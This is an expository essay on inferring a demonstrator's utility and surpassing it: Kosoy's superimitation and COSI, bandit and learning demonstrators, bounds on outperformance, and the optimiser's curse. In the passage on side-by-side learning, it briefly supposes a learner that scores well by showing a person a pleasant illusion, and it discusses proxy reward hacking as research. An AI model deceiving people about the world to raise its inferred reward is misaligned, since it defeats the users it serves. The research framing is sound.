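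The two functions still rank risky options differently. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed run of one good observation and a gamble with a 60% chance of an endless run and a 40% chance of no run. The gamble is better under the first function (0.6 against 0.5), but the guaranteed run is better under the second (0.67 against 0.6). If the demonstrator never faces such a gamble, the learner cannot tell which function the demonstrator has. The commenter's policy always takes the same action, so its agency is low even though it is optimal. The commenter suspected that the problem also arises at infinite agency, but had no example.

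This kind of ambiguity does little harm to a learner with the same options and beliefs as the demonstrator, because the same policy is best either way. It matters more if the learner has options that the demonstrator lacked.

### What mistakes reveal

A learner that knows how the demonstrator errs does not need a nearly perfect demonstrator. If it has the complete policy of the player with β = 10, and knows β, it can use the log-odds formula to calculate that the two moves differ in utility by exactly 0.1, even though the player still leaves a gap of 2.7 percentage points. A perfect player would always choose the better move, which would reveal the order of the moves but not the difference in utility. The imperfect player is therefore more informative in this case, which is the reverse of what Kosoy presumes.

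The learner can do this only because it knows that the mistakes are Boltzmann noise and how large β is. Kosoy's measure assumes neither, so it can apply to any policy, but it gives the learner less help in separating mistakes from goals.

Very good demonstrators bring a different problem when the record is finite, because they make so few mistakes that each one has a large effect on the learner's estimate. If a demonstrator chooses A over B 99 times in 100, the estimated log-odds are ln 99, or about 4.6, with a standard error of about 1.0, compared with 0.22 for 70 choices in 100. A second choice of B would lower the estimate from 4.6 to 3.9.

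The standard error is larger partly because the estimate is larger. As a share of the estimate, it is 22% for the 99% demonstrator and 26% for the 70% one. With 100 choices, this share is smallest, about 15%, for a demonstrator that chooses the better option about 92% of the time, so the most informative demonstrator by this measure is good but visibly imperfect. Kosoy's learner would have none of these errors because it has the complete policy.

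Often a learner needs to know only which option is better. Suppose it watches a demonstrator choose between two options three times, assumes that the demonstrator is usually right, and adopts whichever option it chose more often. If the demonstrator is right with probability p, independently each time, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Subtracting p gives the learner's gain:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

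| Demonstrator is right | Learner is right | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | −8.4 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 4.8 |
| 79% | 88.6% | 9.6 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 7.2 |
| 99% | 99.97% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gain is zero at p = 0.5, where the choices carry no information, and at p = 1, where the demonstrator makes no mistakes. It peaks at about 0.096, when p is about 0.79. For the β = 10 player, majority voting raises the chance of choosing the better move from 73.1% to 82.2%. The better move raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, so the learner wins 0.9 percentage points more often, a third of the 2.7 points it would gain by always choosing the better move.

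In this example, at least, errors do not cancel the gain if the demonstrator is right more than half the time. If p is below 0.5, as when a player usually falls for the same trap, the learner does worse than the demonstrator. The learner cannot tell from the three choices alone whether p is above or below 0.5.

The gain peaks at p = 0.79 because the learner sees only three choices. If the demonstrator is right 51% of the time, a learner that sees three choices improves on it by only half a percentage point. A learner with the complete policy would know which option the demonstrator chooses more often, and would gain 49 points. Such a learner gains 1 − p for any p above 0.5, so the gain is largest when the demonstrator is barely better than chance.

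### Demonstrators that explore

Better evidence for Kosoy's worry comes from settings where the demonstrator does not yet know which option is best. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. The learner sees the demonstrator's choices, but only the demonstrator sees the resulting rewards. The demonstrator's regret is the total reward it loses, on average, by not choosing the best arm every time.

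One kind of demonstrator tries every arm in turn and permanently drops an arm once it looks clearly worse than the best. The moment when it drops an arm reveals how bad that arm is, because a large difference shows up sooner than a small one. In one version, after n tries of each arm in a task of T rounds, the demonstrator drops an arm if its average reward is lower than the best by at least

2√(2 ln T / n)

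In a task of 10,000 rounds, a learner that sees the demonstrator drop an arm after 295 tries can infer that the arm's average reward is about 0.5 below the best arm's. If the demonstrator drops it after 1,842 tries, the difference is about 0.2. Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the demonstrator tries the arm. Averaging the rewards would give about the same rate, so watching the choices is nearly as informative as seeing the rewards. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

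With two arms, the regret R is the difference Δ between the arms' average values multiplied by the number of times the demonstrator picks the worse one. The error is therefore proportional to √(Δ/R), so halving it requires four times the regret. In simulations with arms worth 1 and 0.5 on average, the squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to regret for two demonstrators that explored by different amounts. With four arms, the worst was the hardest to estimate because the demonstrator stopped picking it soonest.

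So a learner cannot accurately estimate everything a demonstrator avoids if that demonstrator wastes little. In these bandits, a demonstrator that leaves more room for improvement also reveals more. This fits Kosoy's worry about good demonstrators, but it contradicts the presumption that inference becomes perfect as the demonstrator approaches optimal behaviour.

High regret alone does not make a demonstrator useful to learn from. Guo and colleagues describe a demonstrator that picks arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever has done best. It has more regret than an efficient explorer, but it explores for the same time whether the arms are close or far apart, so its choices reveal which arm looked best but not how much the arms differ. The learner also has to know how the demonstrator decides when to stop exploring. A simpler method that counts how often the demonstrator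 chose each arm but ignores the details of its rule keeps a fixed error however long the record is. If the learner knows the rule but not its constants, it can still work out that one arm is, say, twice as far from the best as another.

A learner hardly needs these estimates just to find the best arm, which in a long enough record is very likely the one the demonstrator chose most often. Suppose two arms differ by 0.5 in mean reward and the demonstrator drops the worse one after trying it 295 times. The demonstrator's regret over 10,000 rounds is then about 147. A learner that chooses the best arm from the start would beat the demonstrator's average over the whole record by about 0.015 per round, but would do no better than the demonstrator did after dropping the worse arm.

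Estimates of the other arms are useful for decisions besides finding the best one. Guo and colleagues tested the method on battery charging, where each arm is a charging protocol and the reward is the battery's lifetime. The learner used the record of a simulated search for the best of 20 protocols to estimate battery lifetimes under the others, without rerunning the experiments. Its estimates improved as the record grew. Someone who could no longer use the best protocol could use these estimates to choose which to try next.

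### Demonstrators that are still learning

People also change as they practise. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares demonstrators that learn by trial and error with Boltzmann-rational demonstrators whose policies stay fixed. Its simplest example has two buttons, A and B. A usually produces an apple and B usually produces a banana, but the outcomes swap with probability ε. The learner tries to infer which fruit the demonstrator prefers.

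If ε is 0.5, the buttons make no difference. A fixed demonstrator that knows this presses each button half the time and reveals nothing. But when a demonstrator that is still learning presses A and receives an apple, it becomes more likely to press A again if it prefers apples and less likely if it prefers bananas. This change reveals its preference, even though its final behaviour would not. When ε is small, the buttons work reliably and the fixed demonstrator reveals more.

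Giles and Chan found a similar pattern in a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions. The demonstrator that was still learning revealed more than the fixed one when β was 2, but less when β was 10. In another environment, they used reward shaping to choose four reward functions that lead to the same fixed policy. The learner learned nothing about which was correct from watching the fixed demonstrator, but it could identify the true reward with near certainty over 500 demonstrations by watching one that was still learning, with β at 5.

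The learner benefits only if it models the demonstrator as learning. When Giles and Chan had it treat a learning demonstrator as fixed, the probability it gave to the true reward stayed barely above the chance level of 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations did the most damage, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording them. A learner that correctly assumed some kind of learning usually did well, even with the wrong settings for the learning process.

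*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) infers a reward from the direction in which a demonstrator improves. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that after each round of practice, the demonstrator adjusts its policy in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest. For a racing driver, the features might be speed and safety. If taking corners faster would gain two units of speed and lose one unit of safety, a driver who slows down must weight a unit of safety more than twice as heavily as a unit of speed. Each adjustment constrains the weights, and the learner finds the weights that best explain all the adjustments.

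The method needs a demonstrator that is still improving. Once no change would improve its policy, the demonstrator stops adjusting it, and the learner has no adjustments to infer the weights from. Observing more steps of improvement cannot remove all the error in the weights, because part of it comes from estimating how each adjustment would affect the features. That part shrinks only when those estimates become more accurate.

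A demonstrator who is still practicing also gets into situations that an expert avoids. Ramponi and colleagues point out that a driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations, and the driver's reactions show which ones to avoid. A learner that watches only experts may never see these situations, and so may not know what to do in them.

A learner may not see the demonstrator's policy directly or know how quickly the demonstrator adapts. Ramponi and colleagues first estimate each successive policy from recorded behaviour, then infer the reward and the speed of adaptation together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also works from recorded states and actions, but assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's learning rate and that this rate is small.

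*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies how much a learner can infer from weaker assumptions. In one setting, it assumes only that the demonstrator is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In another, it assumes that the demonstrator converges on Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that none are possible for others. The explore-then-commit demonstrator illustrates the difficulty with assuming only no regret, since its average loss shrinks towards zero but its choices never reveal how much better one arm is than another.

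In all of this work, the learner can make up for the demonstrator's imperfection because it knows something about how the demonstrator chooses or learns. Kosoy's dilemma is most serious for a learner without that knowledge.

### Giving the learner an advantage

Even a learner that removes every random mistake has limited room to improve. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of notes, describes a possible "imitation plateau", where AI systems reach roughly human ability by imitating people and then stop improving for a time. They might do somewhat better than people by running faster, making fewer random errors, or imitating a person on a good day. But choosing the move a chess player would make most often will not find a brilliant sacrifice that the player almost never considers.

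Kosoy's first remedy is to give the learner more actions or observations than the demonstrator has. For example, the learner might be a robot that is stronger than its teacher. In one version, each of the learner's actions and observations corresponds to one of the demonstrator's. The learner translates its experience into the demonstrator's terms and applies the demonstrator's utility function to the result. Kosoy objects that an AI having the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from the person having it.

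In another version, the learner and the demonstrator act side by side. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's reward but only the person knows the reward. Kosoy's learner differs because it knows the person's full policy in advance. It also sees everything the person sees and does. But if the utility function scores the person's observations, the learner can succeed by showing the person a pleasant illusion. Kosoy calls this an experience machine, and adds that nobody knows how to build a learner that can fully observe a person.

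A utility function that scored the actual state of the world instead of anyone's observations might avoid the illusion, but Kosoy treats this as a separate open problem. Kosoy would find even a solution somewhat disappointing, because the learner's advantage would come from better inputs and outputs rather than better thinking. The resulting system might be very uncompetitive.

Kosoy prefers to give the learner more computing power. In this model, agents can act on the outside world, run programs and observe the results. The learner can run the same programs faster than the demonstrator, or run programs the demonstrator cannot. Kosoy acknowledges that this is formally similar to adding actions and observations, since a computer is a kind of input and output channel, but considers it a better model of cognitive power.

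More computing power helps with the dilemma because a demonstrator can do its best with its own resources and still leave room for a learner with more to improve on it. Suppose a chess player has time to consider only two moves, which win 50% and 60% of the time, and always chooses the better one. A learner with more time finds a third move that wins 70% of the time. If the learner knows that the player never considered this move, it can infer that the player wants to win and play the third move, which raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points.

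If the learner wrongly models the player as having considered all three moves, it will treat the player's choice as evidence that the player does not want to win. So the learner needs an accurate model of the demonstrator's limits as well as a way to overcome them. This approach fits Kosoy's general view of human irrationality. People often change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational. Kosoy takes this as a sign that the behaviour came from limited information or computing power, random noise, or errors that would disappear under better conditions, rather than from their values.

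More computing power also makes the ambiguity in Kosoy's failed conjecture important, because the learner can reach situations that the demonstrator could not. Kosoy warned that superimitation might require two utility functions to agree beyond the paths the demonstrator takes.

Kosoy expects the mathematics will have to describe a limit in which both agents can run every computation, but approach that ability at different speeds. The demonstrator could then become agentic enough for the learner to infer its utility accurately, while the learner stayed ahead of it. But the learner's lead would shrink as both approached optimal behaviour. To outperform the demonstrator, the learner would have to lose less from errors in the inferred utility than it gained from its lead, all the way to the limit.

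### From superimitation to COSI

Superimitation is part of a larger proposal for an AI that pursues its user's goals. Kosoy first called the proposal PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and now calls it Computational Superimitation (COSI). In outline, the AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. In each one, it looks for agents, identifies its user among them and infers that user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses.

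COSI is also supposed to give the learner its knowledge of the complete policy. Watching a person does not show what they would have done in other circumstances, and it is unclear whether their muscle movements, brain activity or inner monologue should count as their actions. COSI would treat the person as a program that the universe is running, and that program determines what the person would do in every circumstance. Kosoy speculates that the policy might then include some of the person's thoughts as well as their visible behaviour.

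In 2023 Kosoy described the proposal as an informal model, which researchers would first have to turn into a rigorous toy model and then into a realistic one. In a later review, Kosoy reported progress on what had been by far the biggest problem with the underlying framework, a strange restriction on the values it could represent. Because of this restriction, for example, the AI might ignore a user's wish for certain computations not to happen. The preferred remedy depends on a detailed analysis of agents that can run their own computations, which was still to come when Kosoy wrote the review.

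Related research has continued into 2026, with a paper on sequence prediction in April, but COSI is still a research programme and not a finished method. Kosoy hopes people will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on it or on a successor. Before that, Kosoy wants researchers to develop the theory much further and to check its assumptions against other sciences and on scaled-down models.

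## When do optimisation gains exceed estimation error?

Kosoy worries that errors in the inferred utility might cancel the benefit of optimising it well. A short calculation shows how small the errors must be to rule this out.

### From errors in utility to lost utility

Suppose the demonstrator's true reward function is R* and the learner infers R̂, measured on the same scale. For every policy, the expected returns under the two functions differ by at most e. The learner adopts π̂, the policy with the highest return under R̂, while π* is the policy that is really best. Then

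J(π* | R*) ≤ J(π* | R̂) + e ≤ J(π̂ | R̂) + e ≤ J(π̂ | R*) + 2e

The learner underestimates the value of the best policy by at most e, overestimates the value of its own policy by at most e, and scores its own policy at least as high as the best one. Its policy therefore falls short of the best policy by at most 2e. The demonstrator falls short by the suboptimality gap. If this gap is larger than 2e, the learner outperforms the demonstrator by at least the gap minus 2e.

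In the two-move position, the chess player with β = 10 leaves a gap of 2.7 percentage points. A learner whose estimates are all within 1 point of the truth loses at most 2 points, so it is sure to do better than the player.

The factor of 2 is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the errors can be as large as 3 points, and the learner rates both a 60% move and a 54% move at 57%. It may then play the worse move and lose the full 6 points.

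Real learners also plan imperfectly. If the learner's policy scores p below the best possible under R̂, the same inequalities give a loss of at most 2e + p. In the chess example, with errors of up to 1 point, the guarantee holds as long as the planning shortfall is less than 0.7 points.

### How many demonstrations this takes

Estimates based on n independent observations usually have errors that shrink as 1/√n. If e = c/√n, where c is a constant, the gap exceeds 2e when

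n > 4c² / gap²

The constant c depends on the problem. With c = 1, a gap of 0.1 needs more than 400 demonstrations and a gap of 0.01 needs more than 40,000.

Skilled demonstrators may also reveal less per demonstration. With two-armed bandits, Guo and colleagues found that the error depends on the demonstrator's total regret, which is the number of choices multiplied by the average gap. If e = c/√(n × gap), the requirement becomes n > 4c²/gap³. A gap half as large then requires eight times as many demonstrations, rather than four times as many.

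| Gap | Demonstrations needed if e = 1/√n | Demonstrations needed if e = 1/√(n × gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | more than 100 | more than 500 |
| 0.1 | more than 400 | more than 4,000 |
| 0.05 | more than 1,600 | more than 32,000 |
| 0.01 | more than 40,000 | more than 4,000,000 |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that utility runs from 0 to 1, that the same error bound holds for every policy, that the learner plans perfectly, and that its model of the demonstrator is correct. The choice of c = 1 is arbitrary, and c = 3 would make every figure nine times as large.

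On these assumptions, enough demonstrations will bring 2e below any fixed gap, but for any fixed number of demonstrations, the gap will be below 2e if the demonstrator is good enough. So Kosoy's worry about the rationality limit can be correct even if more data always helps.

Worst-case guarantees follow the same square law with much larger constants. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) calculated how many demonstrations two older bounds require in small grid worlds. They measured the learner's loss as a share of the difference between the best policy and a random one. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 1.6 million demonstrations, and a bound by Syed and Schapire requires about 3.7 million. Doubling the permitted loss to 0.2 cuts both figures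 to a quarter. The two bounds correspond to c values of about 64 and 96 in the formula above. Learners often do well with far fewer demonstrations than these bounds require.

### A condition for problems with many steps

Brown and colleagues prove a related condition for learners that estimate a reward for each state. They write the estimate as a weighted sum of features, R̂(s) = wᵀφ(s). Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w lists their weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be as complex as the outputs of a neural network. The true reward is R*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the error in state s. The learner is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrations if

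J(π* | R*) − J(D | R*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the suboptimality gap. D is the set of recorded demonstrations, and J(D | R*) is their average return, so a demonstrator who was lucky while being recorded will seem to leave less room for improvement. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in any state. Each policy accumulates a total of each feature over time, with later steps discounted, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learner's total and the best policy's total for any single feature.

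The theorem therefore requires the demonstrator to perform poorly enough, the reward error to be small enough, and the learner to visit roughly the same mix of states as the best policy.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the best policy earns 8 and the demonstrations earn 5 on average, so the gap is 3. If the learner's reward is wrong by at most 0.05 in every state, the last term is 2 × 0.05 / 0.1, or 1. The guarantee then holds as long as every feature total is within 2 of the best policy's. If the reward could be wrong by 0.15, the last term would be 3, equal to the gap, so no learner could meet the condition.

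The last term corresponds to 2e in the simpler condition. An error of at most ‖ε‖∞ at each step adds up to at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) over the sequence, so we can use this bound as e. A longer horizon increases the last term, but it also gives the demonstrator more time to lose utility. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ converts the condition to averages per step. If we ignore ε_Φ, the condition then holds when the demonstrator's average loss per step is more than twice the largest error in the reward.

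The requirement about states is stricter than it needs to be. If π̂ is the best policy under R̂, then π* cannot score higher than π̂ under R̂, and the proof works without ε_Φ. If the learner plans imperfectly, its planning shortfall p can replace ε_Φ whenever p is smaller. For example, if two routes to work are equally good but pass different landmarks, a learner that takes one while π* takes the other may have a large ε_Φ and lose nothing. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign before the reward-error term, but the preceding steps give the plus sign in the theorem.)

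Brown and colleagues point out that the learner and the demonstrator must share a set of states, but their actions and the effects of those actions can differ. The theorem therefore also covers Kosoy's proposal to give the learner more actions than the demonstrator. In that case, there can be a large gap between the demonstrator's performance and the best the learner could achieve, even if the demonstrator acts optimally with the actions it has.

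The paper focuses on reducing the reward error and shows how rankings can help. Ranking one trajectory above another rules out every reward function that orders them the other way. Under simplifying assumptions, each comparison of a randomly chosen pair removes about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons remove 99% of the original set of wrong functions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such random comparisons are not available in practice.

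Removing 99% of the wrong reward functions may also reduce the error much less than it seems to. With 50 features, the possible weights fill a 50-dimensional region. If the region shrinks evenly in every direction, cutting its volume by 99% narrows each weight's range by only about 9%.

### A condition for noisy rewards

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, give a condition that does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. In their model, the demonstrator optimises a noisy impression of the true reward. The noise may come from limited attention or observation errors, and it is drawn afresh for each choice of action. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with a lower β when there is more noise.

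The learner is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrations from a state s if

V*(s) − V_D(s) > (2√2 R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(E[Φ − βΨ])

V*(s) is the expected return of the best policy from state s, and V_D(s) is the average return of the demonstrations. R_max is the largest possible magnitude of a reward, and β is the rationality parameter of the learner's own policy. Φ and Ψ are positive quantities that depend on the state and the values of the actions there. Φ also depends on the width of a narrow bell curve that approximates the best policy's choice of action. E is the average over the states the best policy visits.

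Huo and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations must be poor enough, that a long horizon makes the condition harder to meet, and that β must be high enough, which they interpret as the learned reward being close to the true one. These conclusions resemble the earlier theorem's requirements. Their theorem describes Φ and Ψ only as polynomials with these properties, so it gives the direction of each effect but not a threshold that a researcher could calculate.

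The horizon has a larger effect here than in Brown and colleagues' theorem, because 1 − γ is squared. Each reward lies between −R_max and R_max, so no gap can exceed 2R_max/(1 − γ). The condition can therefore hold only if E[Φ − βΨ] is below (1 − γ)²/2, which is 0.005 when γ = 0.9 and 0.00005 when γ = 0.99.

The two theorems also describe different kinds of error. In Brown and colleagues' theorem, ε(s) is a bias, because the learner makes the same mistake about a state every time. The errors in Huo and colleagues' theorem are noise that changes from one choice to the next, so their condition does not apply to a learner that has inferred a biased reward.

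Huo and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much a policy can gain by becoming less noisy. The bound is proportional to the square root of the reduction in noise, so a reduction four times as large only doubles the bound. They use this relationship to improve how a learner infers rewards from ranked trajectories.

### Errors that do no harm

A learner that meets any of these conditions is certain to outperform the demonstrator, but one that meets none of them may still do so.

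The reason is that the learner uses its estimates only to choose a policy. If it overestimates every policy by 30 points, e is 30 points and the bound allows a loss of 60. But the errors leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so the learner still chooses the best one and loses nothing. Doubling every reward is just as harmless, and so is reward shaping in the environment where the learner inferred the reward. For a learner that plans perfectly, a more exact limit on the loss is

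[J(π̂ | R̂) − J(π̂ | R*)] − [J(π* | R̂) − J(π* | R*)]

This is how much the learner overestimates its own policy, minus how much it overestimates the best one. Errors that the two policies share cancel out. The 2e bound assumes that the learner overestimates its own policy and underestimates the best one, each by the full e.

The learner can outperform the demonstrator even if it ranks the bad policies in the wrong order, as long as it ranks a policy that beats the demonstrator above all of them. In the two-move position, the moves are 10 points apart, so errors of 4 points cannot reverse their order, even though 2e is then 8 points and the player's gap is only 2.7.

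Brown and colleagues give an extreme example with three actions, which lead to a good state, a mediocre state and a terrible state. A learner that assigns a reward of 1 to the good state and 0 to the others will always choose the right action. But the terrible state's true reward can be arbitrarily low, which makes the learner's error arbitrarily large, and the paper's theorem then guarantees nothing. The error would matter if the environment changed so that the good state became unreachable, because the learner would be indifferent between the other two.

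So improving on a demonstrator can be much easier than recovering its reward function. Kim and colleagues similarly say that the theory behind ranking methods guarantees better performance but does not guarantee finding the rewards that make the best policy optimal.

The sample sizes above overstate the difficulty for the same reason. With c = 1, the formula gives about 5,500 choices for the β = 10 player's gap of 2.7 points. But the learner only needs to know which move is better, and after 100 choices that is almost certainly the one the player has chosen more often.

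In another way, a uniform error bound is optimistic. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study proxy rewards, which stand in for an objective nobody can specify exactly. They find that in many realistic cases a proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states, so no useful e exists. This is harmful only if the learner goes to those states, but optimisation can lead it there.

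### Can a learner tell that it will do better?

A learner cannot check these conditions directly, because almost every term in them depends on the true reward, R*. It would need R* to know how much better the demonstrator could have done, how wrong R̂ is, or which states the best policy visits. Its planning shortfall is the only term it can calculate from R̂ alone.

A learner can use R̂ to calculate its predicted improvement over the demonstrator. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the actual improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus 2e. Suppose a learner predicts that it will win 62% of games and that the demonstrator will win 56%, an improvement of 6 percentage points. If both estimates are within 2 points of the truth, the learner's win rate will be at least 2 points higher than the demonstrator's. The 2-point bound on the error has to come from a source other than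 R̂.

Knowing roughly how good the demonstrator is may not help. Kim and colleagues' method relies on upper limits on suboptimality, but a learner applying the 2e condition needs to know a lower limit, the minimum amount by which the demonstrator falls short.

Several later methods give guarantees that a learner can compute from data, but each replaces knowledge of the true reward with another assumption.

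Brown and Niekum (2017) derive a simple worst-case bound in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Then the learner can fall below the demonstrator by at most the largest difference between their totals for any one feature, because the worst case puts all the weight on that feature. The learner can estimate this difference from recordings. But the bound can never show that the learner has outperformed the demonstrator, because any departure from the demonstrator's behaviour is a mistake under some set of weights.

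The learner can do better if it knows which features are good and which are bad. Syed and Schapire proved in 2007 that a learner with this knowledge can guarantee that it performs at least as well as the average demonstration, whatever the sizes of the weights. For example, a driver who crashes less and arrives sooner than the demonstrator has improved, however the demonstrator trades safety against speed.

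Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, extend this idea to individual demonstrations. In a lunar-landing game, the costs might be the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. If the learner has a lower cost than a demonstration on every feature, it is better for any positive weights. Shah and colleagues train the learner to beat the demonstrations on every cost by a margin, then count the demonstrations it fails to beat by that margin on at least one cost. If there are S of these among N demonstrations, the learner will on average match or beat a new demonstration on every cost at a rate of at least

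1 − S/N

With 30 such demonstrations out of 100, the guaranteed rate is 70%. The guarantee assumes that the demonstrations are independent samples from one source and that the features meet some technical conditions. The weights can differ between demonstrations, as they might if the demonstrator gets tired or improves.

A learner can raise the demonstrator's utility without meeting this standard. Shah and colleagues tested T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. It scored 199, compared with 116 for the demonstrations. But it moved the cart much more than the demonstrators did, so it matched or beat a demonstration on every cost only 4% as often as a randomly chosen demonstration would. Whether T-REX raised the demonstrator's utility depends on how much the demonstrator minds the extra movement.

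Brown and Niekum's main method samples reward functions with Bayesian IRL and calculates how far the learner's policy falls short of the best policy under each one. It then sorts these losses to estimate how large the loss could plausibly be. To be 95% confident of covering 95% of the posterior probability, a learner with 1,000 independent samples would take the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, which allows for sampling error. The method fixes the scale of the rewards by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1.

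Trinh and colleagues use the same approach to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. In a 5 × 5 grid with four features, the bounds on the robot's loss were close to zero after five or six demonstrations, whereas the older worst-case bounds required millions. The simulated demonstrators in these tests usually acted optimally. In a separate test with noisy demonstrations, the robot's judgement of whether it had seen enough stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

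Their method can also check for improvement over a baseline policy. For each sampled reward function, the robot calculates

(value of its own policy − value of the baseline) / value of the baseline

The robot then finds a level of improvement that it will exceed with high probability. Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% improvement. The robot's decisions about whether it had improved enough had F1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is the maximum and both false alarms and missed successes lower the score. Most of the extra errors at higher thresholds were cases where the robot had improved enough but did not yet conclude that it had.

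If the baseline were a clone of the demonstrator, this would directly test whether the learner outperforms it. The percentage would still depend on an arbitrary zero point. Raising a value from 50 to 60 is a 20% improvement, but adding 100 to both numbers makes it less than 7%. The sign of the improvement does not depend on the zero point as long as the baseline's value is positive.

The larger weakness is that the learner relies on its model of the demonstrator. Both methods assume Boltzmann rationality with a β chosen in advance. If the demonstrator is the player who takes every undefended pawn, nearly all the sampled reward functions would place a high value on pawns. The learner could then be highly confident that it had outperformed the player when it had only become better at taking pawns.

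**A correlated reward.** Laidlaw and colleagues avoid both a model of the demonstrator and a uniform limit on errors. They assume only that the proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations that some reference policy encounters. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two usually go together when people drive normally. They prove a lower bound on how much a policy optimised for the proxy improves on the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a related bound. If the demonstrator is the reference policy and the inferred reward is the proxy, the learner's true improvement is at least

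rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the learner's average advantage over the demonstrator on the inferred reward. χ² measures how much the learner's mix of states and actions differs from the demonstrator's, and is zero if they are identical and grows quickly if the learner often does things the demonstrator rarely does. The improvement and G are both measured per step, in standard deviations of the relevant reward across the demonstrator's behaviour.

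Suppose that G is 1 and χ² is 2. If r is 0.8, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6, so the learner improves by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If r is 0.6, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8, which is negative and guarantees nothing. For a positive G, the bound is positive when

G² > (1 − r²)χ²

so with these numbers the correlation must be above about 0.71. If the learner departed further from the demonstrator and χ² rose to 5 for the same G, the correlation would have to be above about 0.89.

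This condition allows large errors in situations the demonstrator rarely encounters, but a learner that spends much time in them needs a higher correlation. The learner can estimate G and χ² from recordings and its own behaviour, but it cannot calculate r without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a learned reward should correlate well with the true one if it is accurate for behaviour like that in its training data. Someone could check this by asking the demonstrator to score a sample of that behaviour. Liu and colleagues' bound also requires the learner to do only things the demonstrator has some chance of doing, so it cannot cover a winning move the demonstrator would never play.

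## How hard should a learner optimise a utility it has only estimated?

Liu and colleagues' bound gets weaker as the learner's behaviour moves away from the demonstrator's. But the learner has to behave differently to outperform the demonstrator, and the harder it optimises its estimated utility, the further it moves. Past some point, optimising harder can make the learner worse at achieving what the demonstrator wants.

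### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a learner estimates the values of three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate is right on average, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The learner picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is the largest of three random errors, which averages 0.85, so the learner expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The effect grows with the number of options. The largest of 10 such errors averages 1.54, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.24.

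The learner is disappointed here but loses nothing by its choice, because the options are equally good. When options differ in value, the learner may also choose the wrong one. In their 2007 correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler calculated both effects for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
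|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse does more harm when the learner knows some options much better than others. Suppose one option is worth 0.5 and the learner knows this exactly, while ten others are worth 0 and the learner's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of the ten will look better than the good option 97.5% of the time. A learner that watches a demonstrator is often in this position, because it has plenty of evidence about what the demonstrator usually does and little about everything else.

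Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 1.0 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 should shrink to 0.8. An estimate of 1.3 whose error has a standard deviation of 1.5 should shrink to 0.4, so the option that looked worse is the better choice. If all the errors were the same size, shrinking would remove the disappointment but leave the choice unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir's learner already makes this adjustment, because it optimises the average reward over its posterior. The adjustment is reliable only if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are accurate.

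### Small errors on the demonstrations, large errors afterwards

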